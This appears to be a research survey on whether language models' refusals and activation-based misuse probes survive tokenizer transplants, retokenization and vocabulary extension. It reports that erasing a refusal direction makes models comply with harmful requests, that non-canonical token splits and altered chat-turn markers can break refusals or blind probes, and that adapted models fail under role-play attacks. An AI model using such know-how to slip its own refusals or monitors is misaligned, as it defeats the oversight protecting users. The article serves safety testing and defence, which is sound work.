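# Do safety training and internal probes survive changes to a model's vocabulary?

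## Tokens, refusals and probes: the background

A large language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. A program called the tokenizer converts input text into tokens and output tokens back into text. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model, and much of what they build later depends on it: the model's refusals of harmful requests, the classifiers that monitor its internal activations for misuse, and the vectors that researchers add to those activations to change its behavior.

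A developer may want to change a finished model's vocabulary because the old one splits text in some languages into too many tokens, because the model needs new markers for tool calls, or because two models have to share one vocabulary. It is an open question whether refusals and monitors still work after the change. Most of the direct evidence comes from a simpler case, in which researchers leave the model unchanged and give it the same text split into different tokens.

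### How a tokenizer splits text

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it from a data compression method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts with a body of text and a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighboring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats. The size of the final vocabulary is the number of original characters plus the number of merges. In their toy example, the text contains the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The learned merges join "r" to an end-of-word mark, "l" to "o", "lo" to "w", and "e" to the word-final "r". Applying these merges to "lower", which is not in the text, gives "low" and "er".

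Real vocabularies are much larger, and many start from bytes instead of characters. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words get a token each, while others are split into pieces. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) gives the example of "aboard", which is split into "ab" and "oard".

To encode new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters or bytes and applies the learned merges in order of rank until none fits, so the same text always gives the same tokens. The result depends on the ranking as well as the list of merges, and tokenizers can apply the same ranking differently. For example, if the first rule is "ab"+"a" and the second is "a"+"b", two common tokenizers split the string "abababa" differently. SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer library, returns to the top of the list after every merge and produces "aba", "b",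 "aba". Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer finishes with each rule before moving to the next and produces "ab", "ab", "aba". Berglund and van der Merwe proved that the two procedures agree whenever earlier rules build the pieces that later rules join, as they do in any list learned from text. Editing a merge list by hand can remove that guarantee.

The sequence that the tokenizer produces is the canonical tokenization. Other sequences from the same vocabulary decode to the same text, and encoding a text as one of those is retokenization. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, use the word "Tokens" under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. Three of its 52 valid tokenizations are:

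- Tok | ens, the canonical one;
- Tok | en | s;
- T | o | k | e | n | s, one token per character.

For longer text the count explodes. The abstract of their own paper has more than 10^267 tokenizations.

*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) measures distance from the canonical sequence by depth, the number of tokens that a retokenization adds. The second split of "Tokens" has depth 1 and the third has depth 4. Depth is a crude measure, since boundaries can move without adding a token. Geh and colleagues found a model that assigned a probability of 0.9948 to splitting "Hypnopaturist" as Hyp | no | patu | rist, against 0.0004 for the canonical Hyp | nop | atu | rist. Both have four tokens, so the depth is zero. The canonical sequence is the one the tokenizer produces. It is usually also the one to which the model assigns the highest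 probability, but this example is an exception.

### Where the vocabulary touches the model

The vocabulary appears in two places inside the model. The embedding table holds one vector for each token, and the output table turns the model's final vector into one score for each token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some models use a single table for both.

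Everything in between works on vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the standard account. At each token position a running vector, the residual stream, begins as the token's embedding. Each layer adds two contributions to it: one from attention, which brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and one from an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Leaving out details such as normalization, a layer computes

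x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then xᵢ(next) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

A model's layers don't use a token's number in the vocabulary. A new vocabulary affects them only by changing which vectors the embedding table supplies, how many it supplies, and in what order.

A few tokens mark the turns of a conversation and stand for no text that a user would type. The chat template is the rule that puts them in place. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common format in which each turn has an opening marker, the name of the role (system, user or assistant), the message and a closing marker. The prompt ends after the role name of a new assistant turn, and the model writes from there until it produces the closing marker.

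Other model families mark the same roles with different token sequences, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents. Llama 2 puts the user's message between two instruction markers, Llama 3 puts the role's name between two header markers, and Zephyr has a separate marker for each role. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a small model whose developers added the markers of several families to its vocabulary and left 49 empty slots for later ones.

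These tokens are few, but they matter because researchers often read a model's activations at their positions. Arditi and colleagues look for refusal at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares activations with the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. A transplant that replaces the template can therefore remove the position at which someone fitted a monitor.

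### What refusal training adjusts

A pretrained model continues whatever text it gets. Developers teach it to answer, and to refuse, in a later phase called post-training. In the first stage, instruction fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, except that the loss counts only the response tokens. The example responses to harmful requests are refusals. Later stages raise the probability of responses that receive higher rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, all these stages rely on the chat template.

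Safety training can change any weight in the network, but it constrains only the probability of a refusal when the prompts in the training set are encoded as their canonical tokens and wrapped in one particular template.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplants selected weights between aligned models and their unaligned counterparts, and offers some evidence that refusal is located in MLP layers and blocks in the middle of the network. It also cites earlier work in which the safety-critical regions were only about 3% of the parameters. Neither finding places refusal mainly in the two tables that a vocabulary change rewrites. The same paper notes that later fine-tuning can substantially weaken refusals. This complicates any test of an extended vocabulary, because developers usually train the model further after adding tokens, and either step could cause a loss of refusals.

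### Probes, steering vectors and features

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. In its simplest form it takes the activation h at one layer and position and returns the sign of

w·h + b,

where a positive value might mean "harmful request". The weights w and the offset b come from prompts that someone has labeled. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work that informed the misuse probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Their baseline linear probe averages w·h over every token of the prompt and raises an alarm when the resulting score passes a threshold. One of their stronger designs scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Both depend on the number of tokens. If a word breaks into more pieces it gets more terms in the average, and a ten-token window covers less text.

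Kramár and colleagues also found that probes are fragile when inputs differ from the training data. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe is also specific to one model. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) implements a fixed policy for a specific target model and needs that model's activations.

The refusal direction is simpler still. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

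r = mean(h on harmful prompts) − mean(h on harmless prompts).

They did this for every layer and every template position after the instruction, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. When the component along r was erased from every activation, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests began to comply. The result held across 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. But a single direction may be too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

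A steering vector generalizes the first of these interventions. Given a direction v for some behavior, the experimenter replaces h with

h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. Adding the refusal direction is the case v = r.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a second, small network that learns to compress and rebuild the activations of a frozen model. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. An encoder computes z = f(W_e h + b_e), a list with far more entries than h, and a decoder rebuilds h from z. A sparsity constraint keeps all but a few entries of z inactive for any one activation. For a single feature k this comes to

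z_k = f(w_k·h + b_k),

together with a decoder direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the inputs that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) needed only unlabeled activations to learn such features.

People usually fit all of these on activations from canonically tokenized text, because a standard tokenizer produces only that. Wolf and colleagues state this explicitly for their refusal probe and refusal direction. However, models sometimes write non-canonical sequences, mostly in code and in languages other than English, so training or fitting on a model's own raw output can include a few.

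### Four changes to tell apart

| Change | In the weights | In the input |
|---|---|---|
| Same vocabulary, different split (retokenization) | Nothing | Same text, different tokens, each with its original vector |
| Edited text, such as typos | Nothing | Different text, which the tokenizer splits canonically |
| Added tokens (vocabulary extension) | New rows in the embedding and output tables; further training usually moves other weights too | Text that contains a new token gets a different sequence; other text usually keeps its old one |
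| Replaced vocabulary (tokenizer transplant) | New embedding and output tables; the layers between stay as they were unless someone retrains them | The new tokenizer splits all text by its own rules, so many words break in new places |

Retokenization makes the cleanest experiment because it leaves the decoded string unchanged. Any difference in the model's output therefore comes from the split alone, as *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) points out. Typos also change the text, although models seem to confuse them with retokenization. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models did about as well as chance at picking the misspelling from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but retokenized.

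A transplant could do more damage than retokenization in some ways and less in others. In a transplant, a base model receives the vocabulary of another model, the donor, and needs new vectors for the tokens it lacks. Errors in those vectors are a source of damage that no retokenization experiment contains. However, some retokenization experiments search for the most harmful split, while ordinary text under a new tokenizer involves no such search. Retokenization studies also mostly split text into shorter tokens, whereas a donor with a larger vocabulary often produces longer ones that the base model's layers have never received as single vectors.

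### Two opposed expectations

Safety could plausibly survive these changes, because a model's early layers combine the fragments of a word into something close to the vector of the whole word. By the middle layers, where refusal seems to be represented, the original token boundaries may matter little. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a direction that works across languages, even though the same request in two scripts shares hardly any tokens. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the model learned each of those languages from canonically tokenized text.

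The contrary argument is that canonical training, as Wolf and colleagues put it, constrains the model's response at one tokenization of each prompt and leaves all the others unspecified. Pretraining gives a model a great deal of practice at interpreting fragments, because tokenizers often split rare words. Safety training is far smaller and may not generalize as widely. Researchers use the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's abilities carry over to an altered input but its refusals do not.

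Both arguments allow that the model understands the request, but they disagree about what triggers the refusal. The trigger could be the rebuilt meaning or an activation pattern that accompanied harmful requests only in their canonical form. High scores on comprehension tests are consistent with either explanation, so researchers need to test refusals separately.

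## Replacing a model's tokenizer

In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) built Portuguese models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which has a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens. Many of those tokens are useless in Portuguese but still take up memory and slow the model down. They replaced this vocabulary with one of 49,000 tokens chosen for Portuguese, which removed about 68% of the embedding parameters.

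Other developers want two models to share a vocabulary. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, which is simplest when both use the same tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. Averaging the outputs of several models also requires common tokens. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) moved Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 to the tokenizer of Qwen2 and averaged their probabilities with those of a Qwen model. The combination averaged 60.8 over seven benchmarks, against 59.3 for the best of the three models alone. Released products also use transplanted tokenizers, such as Arcee AI's SuperNova-Medius (Liu, Yu and colleagues, *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, 2026).

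### The steps of a transplant

1. Match the vocabularies. The developer lists the tokens that stand for the same text in the donor and the base model. Tokenizers store spaces and bytes in different ways, so it is safer to decode each token to text before comparing.
2. Compute vectors for the missing tokens. Shared tokens keep the base model's own vectors. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the rest.
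3. Fill both tables. Each new token needs a row in the embedding table and another in the output table, unless the model uses one table for both.
4. Map the chat-turn tokens. These have no ordinary text to match and need separate treatment.
5. Test the result, ideally on the behaviors that post-training added as well as on general knowledge.

The overlap between vocabularies varies widely. In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025) found that Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo share about 71,000 tokens (54%), while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 share about 110,000 (86%).

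### Orthogonal Matching Pursuit

Goddard and Fernandes Neto compute the missing vectors with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP), an older technique from signal processing. The idea is to describe a missing token in terms of a few tokens that both models know. If t is the missing token, OMP looks for a set A of at most k shared tokens, and a coefficient α for each, such that

e_t(donor) ≈ Σ α_j · e_j(donor), summed over the tokens j in A.

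It builds the set greedily:

1. Start with the whole donor vector as the residual, the part still to explain.
2. Find the shared token whose donor vector has the largest inner product with the residual, ignoring the sign, and add it to A.
3. Refit the coefficients of all tokens in A by least squares.
4. Subtract the resulting sum from the donor vector. The remainder is the new residual. Repeat until A has k tokens.

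The base model's vector for t is then the same sum over the base model's vectors:

e_t(new) = Σ α_j · e_j(base).

Only the coefficients pass between the two models, so their vectors can have different lengths. In one of the paper's examples, with k = 8, the Portuguese token " várias" ("several") becomes 0.208 times the Spanish " varias", plus 0.161 times " varios", plus 0.151 times " diversas", and so on, down to −0.077 times " Brief".

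A two-dimensional case shows what can go wrong. Suppose two shared tokens have the donor vectors (1,0) and (0,1), their base counterparts are (0,2) and (2,0), and the new token's donor vector is (0.6,0.8). With two coefficients, OMP finds 0.6 and 0.8 and reproduces the donor vector exactly. The base vector is

0.6·(0,2) + 0.8·(2,0) = (1.6,1.2).

With only one coefficient, OMP picks the second token because its inner product, 0.8, is larger. The donor approximation is (0,0.8), which has an error of length 0.6. The base vector is now (1.6,0), which is 1.2 away from (1.6,1.2).

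The error doubled because every vector in this base model is twice as long as in the donor. Relative to the length of the token's vector, the error is 60% in both. If the first token's base vector were (0,6) instead, the two-coefficient result would be (1.6,3.6), the one-coefficient result would still be (1.6,0), and the relative error would rise to 91%. An approximation can therefore be tolerable in the donor but poor in the base model. Liu and colleagues exploit this difference to plant donor tokens that stay inactive until someone transplants them.

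Goddard and Fernandes Neto justify the method by citing evidence that the embedding spaces of independently trained models are roughly rotations of one another, though they don't claim to prove this. When the donor sum is exact, any linear relation between the two spaces is enough, because it preserves weighted sums. If the sum leaves some error, a rotation would keep that error the same size.

They recommend k = 64. OMP also takes little compute. With k = 32, it computed about 41,000 vectors in 74 seconds on one high-end GPU.

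### Other ways to fill the tables

Older methods build each new vector as a weighted average. WECHSEL uses bilingual word embeddings to relate the tokens of two languages, and FOCUS weights the tokens that the vocabularies share. Both methods were meant to be followed by further training. An average has positive weights that sum to one, so it always lies between the vectors being averaged. In the example above, the best average of the two donor vectors is (0.4,0.6), and the corresponding base vector is (1.2,0.8), which has a length of 1.44 when it should be 2. OMP doesn't have this limit because its coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one.

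Another approach is to train a separate network to predict embeddings. The best-known version, ZeTT, trains the network on many randomly sampled tokenizers so that it can predict embeddings for a new one immediately. In Goddard and Fernandes Neto's setup, training the network took 39 hours on eight GPUs, and the transplant then took two minutes. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* improved the training objective, but the average score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model still fell from 61.8 to 53.0 when it received GPT-2's vocabulary this way without further training.

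Distillation across tokenizers is slower and preserves more. The original model acts as the teacher, and a copy with the new vocabulary is the student. Their tokens don't line up, so the method in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* looks for stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both sequences. If the teacher reads "tokens" as "tok" and "ens" while the student reads "token" and "s", the whole word is one such stretch. The teacher's probability for it is

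p = P("tok") · P("ens" after "tok"),

and the student's probability q is the corresponding product over its own tokens. Training then pushes q toward p.

Instruction following is relevant here because, like refusal, it comes from post-training. The method preserved it better in one chat model than in another. On IFEval, a benchmark where a program checks whether the model followed each instruction, the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 76.6 before its move to the Qwen2 tokenizer and 76.3 after. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left it at 65.6. But the chat version of Gemma 2 2B fell from 62.5 to 53.2 under the same distillation, while its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell only from 56.9 to 53.6. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) reports a similar gap for Llama 3.2 3B, which was moved to the Qwen2 tokenizer by a different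 form of distillation. The model came close to its original scores on MMLU and two other question-answering tests but did not recover its instruction following.

### Conversion to bytes

A more radical change is to replace the learned vocabulary with single bytes. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does this to Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). A small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches, the original layers process one vector per patch, and a second small network turns the results back into bytes.

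In the first stage of Bolmo's training, the original layers stayed frozen for 9.8 billion tokens while the new parts learned to reproduce what the old tokenizer and tables had supplied, including the positions of the token boundaries. In the second stage, everything trained together for another 39.3 billion tokens. The inner layers therefore receive patches that begin and end almost where the old tokens did, which makes Bolmo a milder change for them than a transplant, where the old boundaries aren't preserved in this way.

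Bolmo's treatment of post-training is the most relevant part for safety. Ai2 already had a version of Olmo 3 that had learned to follow instructions through reinforcement learning. The team took the difference between that version and the pretrained one, in the Transformer layers only, and added it to the byte model:

W(new) = W(Bolmo) + [W(post-trained Olmo) − W(pretrained Olmo)].

Bolmo's IFEval score rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the 66.9% of the post-trained Olmo model, with no additional training.

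This works only if the post-trained layers are compatible with the pretrained tables, because the byte model's new parts learned to imitate those tables. Minixhofer and colleagues found that they usually are, especially in larger models. They tested instruction following but not refusals. A quick check before using this method to carry over refusals would be to put the pretrained tables back into the safety-trained model, keep its tokenizer, and see whether it still refuses.

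### What the benchmarks measured

Goddard and Fernandes Neto ran three transplants without further training. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. The two simplest methods give every missing token either a vector of zeros ("zeros") or the average of all the base model's vectors ("mean").

| Base model | Vocabulary | Missing vectors | MMLU | GSM8K |
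|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | its own | none | 64.5 | 55.9 |
| | Llama 3 | OMP (k = 64) | 62.2 | 14.6 |
| | Llama 3 | zeros | 58.5 | 3.3 |
| | Llama 3 | mean | 59.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | its own | none | 36.7 | 6.8 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | OMP (k = 64) | 36.4 | 1.4 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | zeros | 36.4 | 1.4 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | mean | 36.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | its own | none | 72.0 | 82.6 |
| | Mistral NeMo | OMP (k = 64) | 70.6 | 78.0 |
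| | Mistral NeMo | zeros | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| | Mistral NeMo | mean | 68.4 | 79.0 |

OMP clearly helps Mistral NeMo. It makes no difference for the small Llama model on these two tests, because the large overlap includes almost all the English tokens that such tests use. The rebuilt vectors are therefore rarely needed. The damage appears in other languages, so a developer who checked only English benchmarks would miss it. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another in 15 languages, OMP lowered the Llama model's score from 40.9% to 34.3%, where guessing gives 33%.

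The collapse in math has a different cause. Mistral NeMo and Qwen split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 takes up to three digits at a time, so "1234" becomes "123" and "4". Goddard and Fernandes Neto suspected that this mismatch caused the collapse. The third transplant supports their explanation, since it was between Mistral NeMo and Qwen and most of the math ability survived.

In the small Llama model, the new split, rather than bad vectors, must have caused nearly all of the loss. The model's original vocabulary has 1,110 number tokens, one for every one-, two- and three-digit string, so the single digits kept their original vectors after the transplant. All three fillings also gave the same score. Of these transplants, this one is the closest to a retokenization experiment, though the model could solve only 7% of the problems to begin with.

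WECHSEL, FOCUS and ZeTT scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU in the Llama test, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to WECHSEL and FOCUS, since the experimenters left out the training that normally follows these methods. After training on two billion tokens of web text, FOCUS recovered to 34.4% and ZeTT to 31.5%, while OMP reached 37.3%.

Corrêa and colleagues used OMP on three sizes of Qwen3, and the losses were larger. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and ENEM is the Brazilian university entrance exam. The last column shows results after further training on about 50 billion tokens of Portuguese.

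| Test, in Portuguese | Before | After transplant | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 60.4 | 33.1 | 62.5 |
| ENEM | 77.6 | 36.0 | 77.5 |
| MMLU | 68.6 | 58.9 | 65.4 |

The losses were also hard to predict. On ENEM the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost only 6 points, where the larger one lost 42.

Both teams worked with models that had only been pretrained. Corrêa and colleagues added refusals afterwards. Their preference data has about 28,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and in 8,275 of them the better answer refuses a harmful request. They generated the worse, compliant answers with a model whose refusal direction had been removed, following Arditi and colleagues. A developer who can repeat post-training in this way doesn't need the old refusals to survive. But the team tested the finished models only on knowledge, instruction following, coding and long texts,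 so the results don't show how well the new refusals work.

### New vectors in a chat model

In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues did use a chat model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT. They fitted one linear map from a donor model's embedding space to Gemma's, using 80% of the ordinary tokens that the two models share. They then replaced the vectors for all the shared tokens in Gemma's embedding table with mapped donor vectors. Gemma kept its tokenizer, output table and chat-turn tokens. This is the reverse of retokenization, because the vectors change while the token boundaries stay the same.

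With vectors from Qwen3-4B, scaled to the usual length of Gemma's own, Gemma performed almost as well as the unmodified model. It scored 77.5% against 78.7% on PIQA, a test of choosing the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task, where guessing gives 50%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, it scored 56.4% against 57.5%. Between 79% and 86% of the tokens in the test questions had replaced vectors, so the model could not have relied on the untouched ones.

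A developer has to run the model to validate transplanted vectors, because vectors can have the right nearest neighbors and still work poorly. When vectors had the right direction but a length of one, about 2% of the normal length for Gemma, the model scored no better than chance. A pure rotation from the Qwen3 space put 98% of held-out tokens nearest to their correct counterparts but left PIQA accuracy at 54%. Kielian and colleagues recovered part of that loss by centering and shifting the rotated vectors.

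The output table may be more sensitive to changes than the input table. Gemma normally uses a single table for both, but the researchers separated them for this experiment. When they let the output table change as well, the PIQA score fell by another 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. They scored the model only by the probabilities it gave to ready-made answers, so they did not test the text it writes, including refusals.

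### Chat-turn tokens

A tokenizer transplant can damage refusals by altering the chat template's tokens, even if it preserves every ordinary word. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracked seven internal features linked to refusal in a model that uses Gemma's template. The features were barely active throughout the text of a harmful answer. Inserting the markers that end a turn and open a new assistant turn made them strongly active, most of all at the role name and the newline after it. The model then stopped complying and refused.

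String matching doesn't help with these markers, because their names differ between model families. If a developer uses OMP for them instead, each new marker's embedding becomes a weighted sum of the embeddings of ordinary words, and the marker probably won't work.

The most conservative option is to keep the base model's chat template. The developer adds the template's markers to the new vocabulary, copies their original vectors into the input and output embedding tables, and checks that an empty conversation produces the same token sequence as before. The check has to include the role names and newlines, because the refusal features were most active at those positions and the donor's tokenizer may split or join these ordinary tokens differently. If the closing marker lacks its original output vector, the model may fail to end its turn.

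Sometimes the developer needs the donor's template, for instance to run two models side by side on identical input. The developer can then copy vectors between markers that have the same function, so the donor's end-of-turn marker gets the vector of the base model's end-of-turn marker. This fails when the templates are structured differently, as those of Llama 3 and Zephyr are, because some positions have no counterpart. The model will then probably need training on the new template.

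### Refusals and probes after a transplant

| Work | Receiving model | Refusal training before the change | Refusal tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard and Fernandes Neto | Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 7B | No | No |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | No, added afterwards | No |
| Minixhofer and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | No | No |
| *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, chat versions | Yes | No |
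| Kielian and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT | Yes | No |

No one appears to have published measurements of refusals or probe accuracy on the same chat model before and after a tokenizer transplant, though some may exist in less visible places, such as the notes to a released model. The indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. Gemma 2 lost far more instruction following than knowledge. Wolf and colleagues found that refusals can fail under retokenization, even though it leaves every vector intact. They also cite a 2025 finding by Qi and others that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. The model picks those tokens through the output table, so a transplant could weaken refusals even if the inner layers still represent the request as harmful.

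The missing test would start from a chat model with known refusal rates and a working probe, and compare six versions on the same prompts:

| Version | Token boundaries | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | Base | Original |
| Unmodified model, text split at the donor's boundaries | Donor | Original |
| Base tokenizer, with OMP copies of some shared tokens | Base | Partly rebuilt |
| Full transplant | Donor | Rebuilt where missing |
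| Full transplant with further training | Donor | Trained |
| Unmodified model with the same further training | Base | Trained |

In the second version, the experimenter runs the donor's tokenizer, then encodes each resulting token separately with the base model's tokenizer. This keeps all the donor's boundaries, although a long token the base model lacks stays in pieces. In the third, OMP rebuilds tokens the base model already has, excluding each token from its own reconstruction. Together, these two versions separate the damage caused by new boundaries from the damage caused by rebuilding tokens, which a full transplant combines. The last version measures how much of any loss comes from the further training alone.

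The experimenter should sort responses to harmful requests into refusals, compliance and nonsense. A badly damaged model may give few harmful answers only because it writes mostly nonsense, so counting only harmful answers would make it look safe. The test should also include harmless requests, to catch a model that has started refusing everything, and languages in which the two vocabularies differ most, since the tokenization of English may hardly change. With 400 harmful prompts and a refusal rate near 95%, the standard error is about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect a serious drop in refusals.

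The probe should run with its old weights and alarm threshold. If the model stops refusing some harmful requests, the probe's readings would also help explain why. If the probe still flags a request that the model now answers, the fault is probably in the output table or the later layers. If the probe misses the request too, the change has affected the model's internal representation of harm, or at least the part of it that the probe can read.

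## Adding tokens to a chat model

A developer who wants a model to handle one more language can keep the old vocabulary and add to it. The main benefit is speed. Qwen2.5 has about 152,000 tokens, but so few of them suit Amharic that the model needs roughly 3.5 times as many steps to process Amharic text as it would with tokens made for the language. Vocabulary extension usually goes as follows:

1. Train a separate tokenizer on text in the new language.
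2. Take its most frequent tokens that the model lacks, often about 10,000, and add them to the vocabulary.
3. Add rows for them to the embedding and output tables.
4. Continue training the model on plain text in the language, such as web pages.

The new rows need starting values. The common choice is the average of the vectors that the model used for the same text before. If the old tokenizer splits a new token into m pieces, then

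e(new) = (e₁ + … + e_m) / m.

Averaging ignores order, so two new tokens built from the same pieces start with identical vectors, and only training can separate them. If another model already has the new tokens, an alternative is to build their vectors as transplants do, by summing the vectors of tokens that both models share.

The last step is the dangerous one for a chat model. Web pages contain no user turns, assistant turns or refusals, so developers train on them without the chat template. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token in a document, so nothing in the data corrects the weights if they drift in a way that weakens refusals. The chat-turn markers are also at risk. Each training step lowers the score of every incorrect token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The end-of-turn marker is never the correct next token on a web page, so these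 steps can only lower its score.

Ideally the developer would train on conversations in the new language, including refusals, but for many languages hardly any exist. The Aya Dataset, a large multilingual collection, has 472 manually written instruction examples in Burmese. The two main remedies are therefore attempts to recover chat behavior from the original model's weights.

### Chat vectors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, leave the chat model alone and train its pretrained version on the new language. They then add the difference that post-training had made to the original:

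τ = θ(chat) − θ(pretrained)

θ(result) = θ(adapted) + τ

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. Bolmo's developers used the same arithmetic to transfer instruction following to a byte model.

The difference τ has no entry for a new token, because neither original model has a row for it. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral with a different vocabulary size, they added half of τ to every weight outside the two token tables. Every row in those tables therefore comes from the adapted pretrained model, including the rows for any chat-turn markers, which that model may hardly have seen. Adding τ to the old tokens' rows and leaving only the new rows unchanged would probably be safer.

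Their main safety test used Llama 2 13B, further trained on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They don't report adding tokens to this model's vocabulary, so the results concern the effects of further training and language rather than a change in vocabulary. GPT-3.5 judged the answers to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven harm categories, and the table gives the percentage it judged unsafe.

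| Version | Insults | Crime | Average of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, adapted, then fine-tuned on Chinese instructions | 66.0 | 37.5 | 21.4 |
| Chat model, adapted, then fine-tuned on the same instructions | 13.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |
| Pretrained model, adapted, plus chat vector | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Pretrained model, adapted, fine-tuned, plus chat vector | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

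When asked where to get drugs, the chat model trained directly on Chinese named pharmacies, the black market and the internet. The adapted model with the chat vector refused, but in English. Its safety advantage disappeared under role-play attacks, where 32.1% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 31.3% for the directly trained chat model. The table has no row for the original Llama 2 chat model, so we can't tell how much safety was lost in adaptation.

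Huang and colleagues also tested Chinese-LLaMA, whose developers did extend Llama's vocabulary with Chinese tokens. With the full chat vector, at most 2.5% of answers in any category were unsafe, but only 20.9% of answers were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised the share of Chinese answers to 99.9%, but it also raised the share of unsafe answers in the insults category from 2.5% to 47.5%. Fine-tuning on Chinese instructions before adding half the vector fixed both problems, but it requires the kind of data that smaller languages lack.

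### ElChat

A chat vector also requires the pretrained model, which some developers don't release. Microsoft, for example, withheld the pretrained versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) therefore extend the chat model itself and repair it afterwards. Their method, ElChat, merges the layers of the adapted model with those of the original chat model, then copies the original vectors of the chat-turn markers back into both tables. The merge is a weighted average along an arc, but an ordinary weighted average worked about as well.

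The researchers extended the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for seven languages: Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. For each extension, they added 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary and trained the model on 500 million tokens of text. A smaller experiment used Qwen3 14B with Amharic, Bengali and Telugu. Training updated only the input and output embedding tables, the two lowest layers and the two highest layers, so the middle layers, where refusal seems to be represented, stayed frozen.

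The table gives percentages averaged over the languages. The first three tests for each model are the safety benchmarks, translated into the new language. IFEval, the instruction-following test, is in English.

| Model and test | Original chat model | Further training only | New tokens and further training | ElChat | Chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | | | | | |
| TruthfulQA | 36 | 53 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
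| ToxiGen | 9 | 14 | 20 | 16 | 22 |
| ImplicitHate | 9 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 20 |
| IFEval | 70 | 37 | 40 | 54 | 39 |
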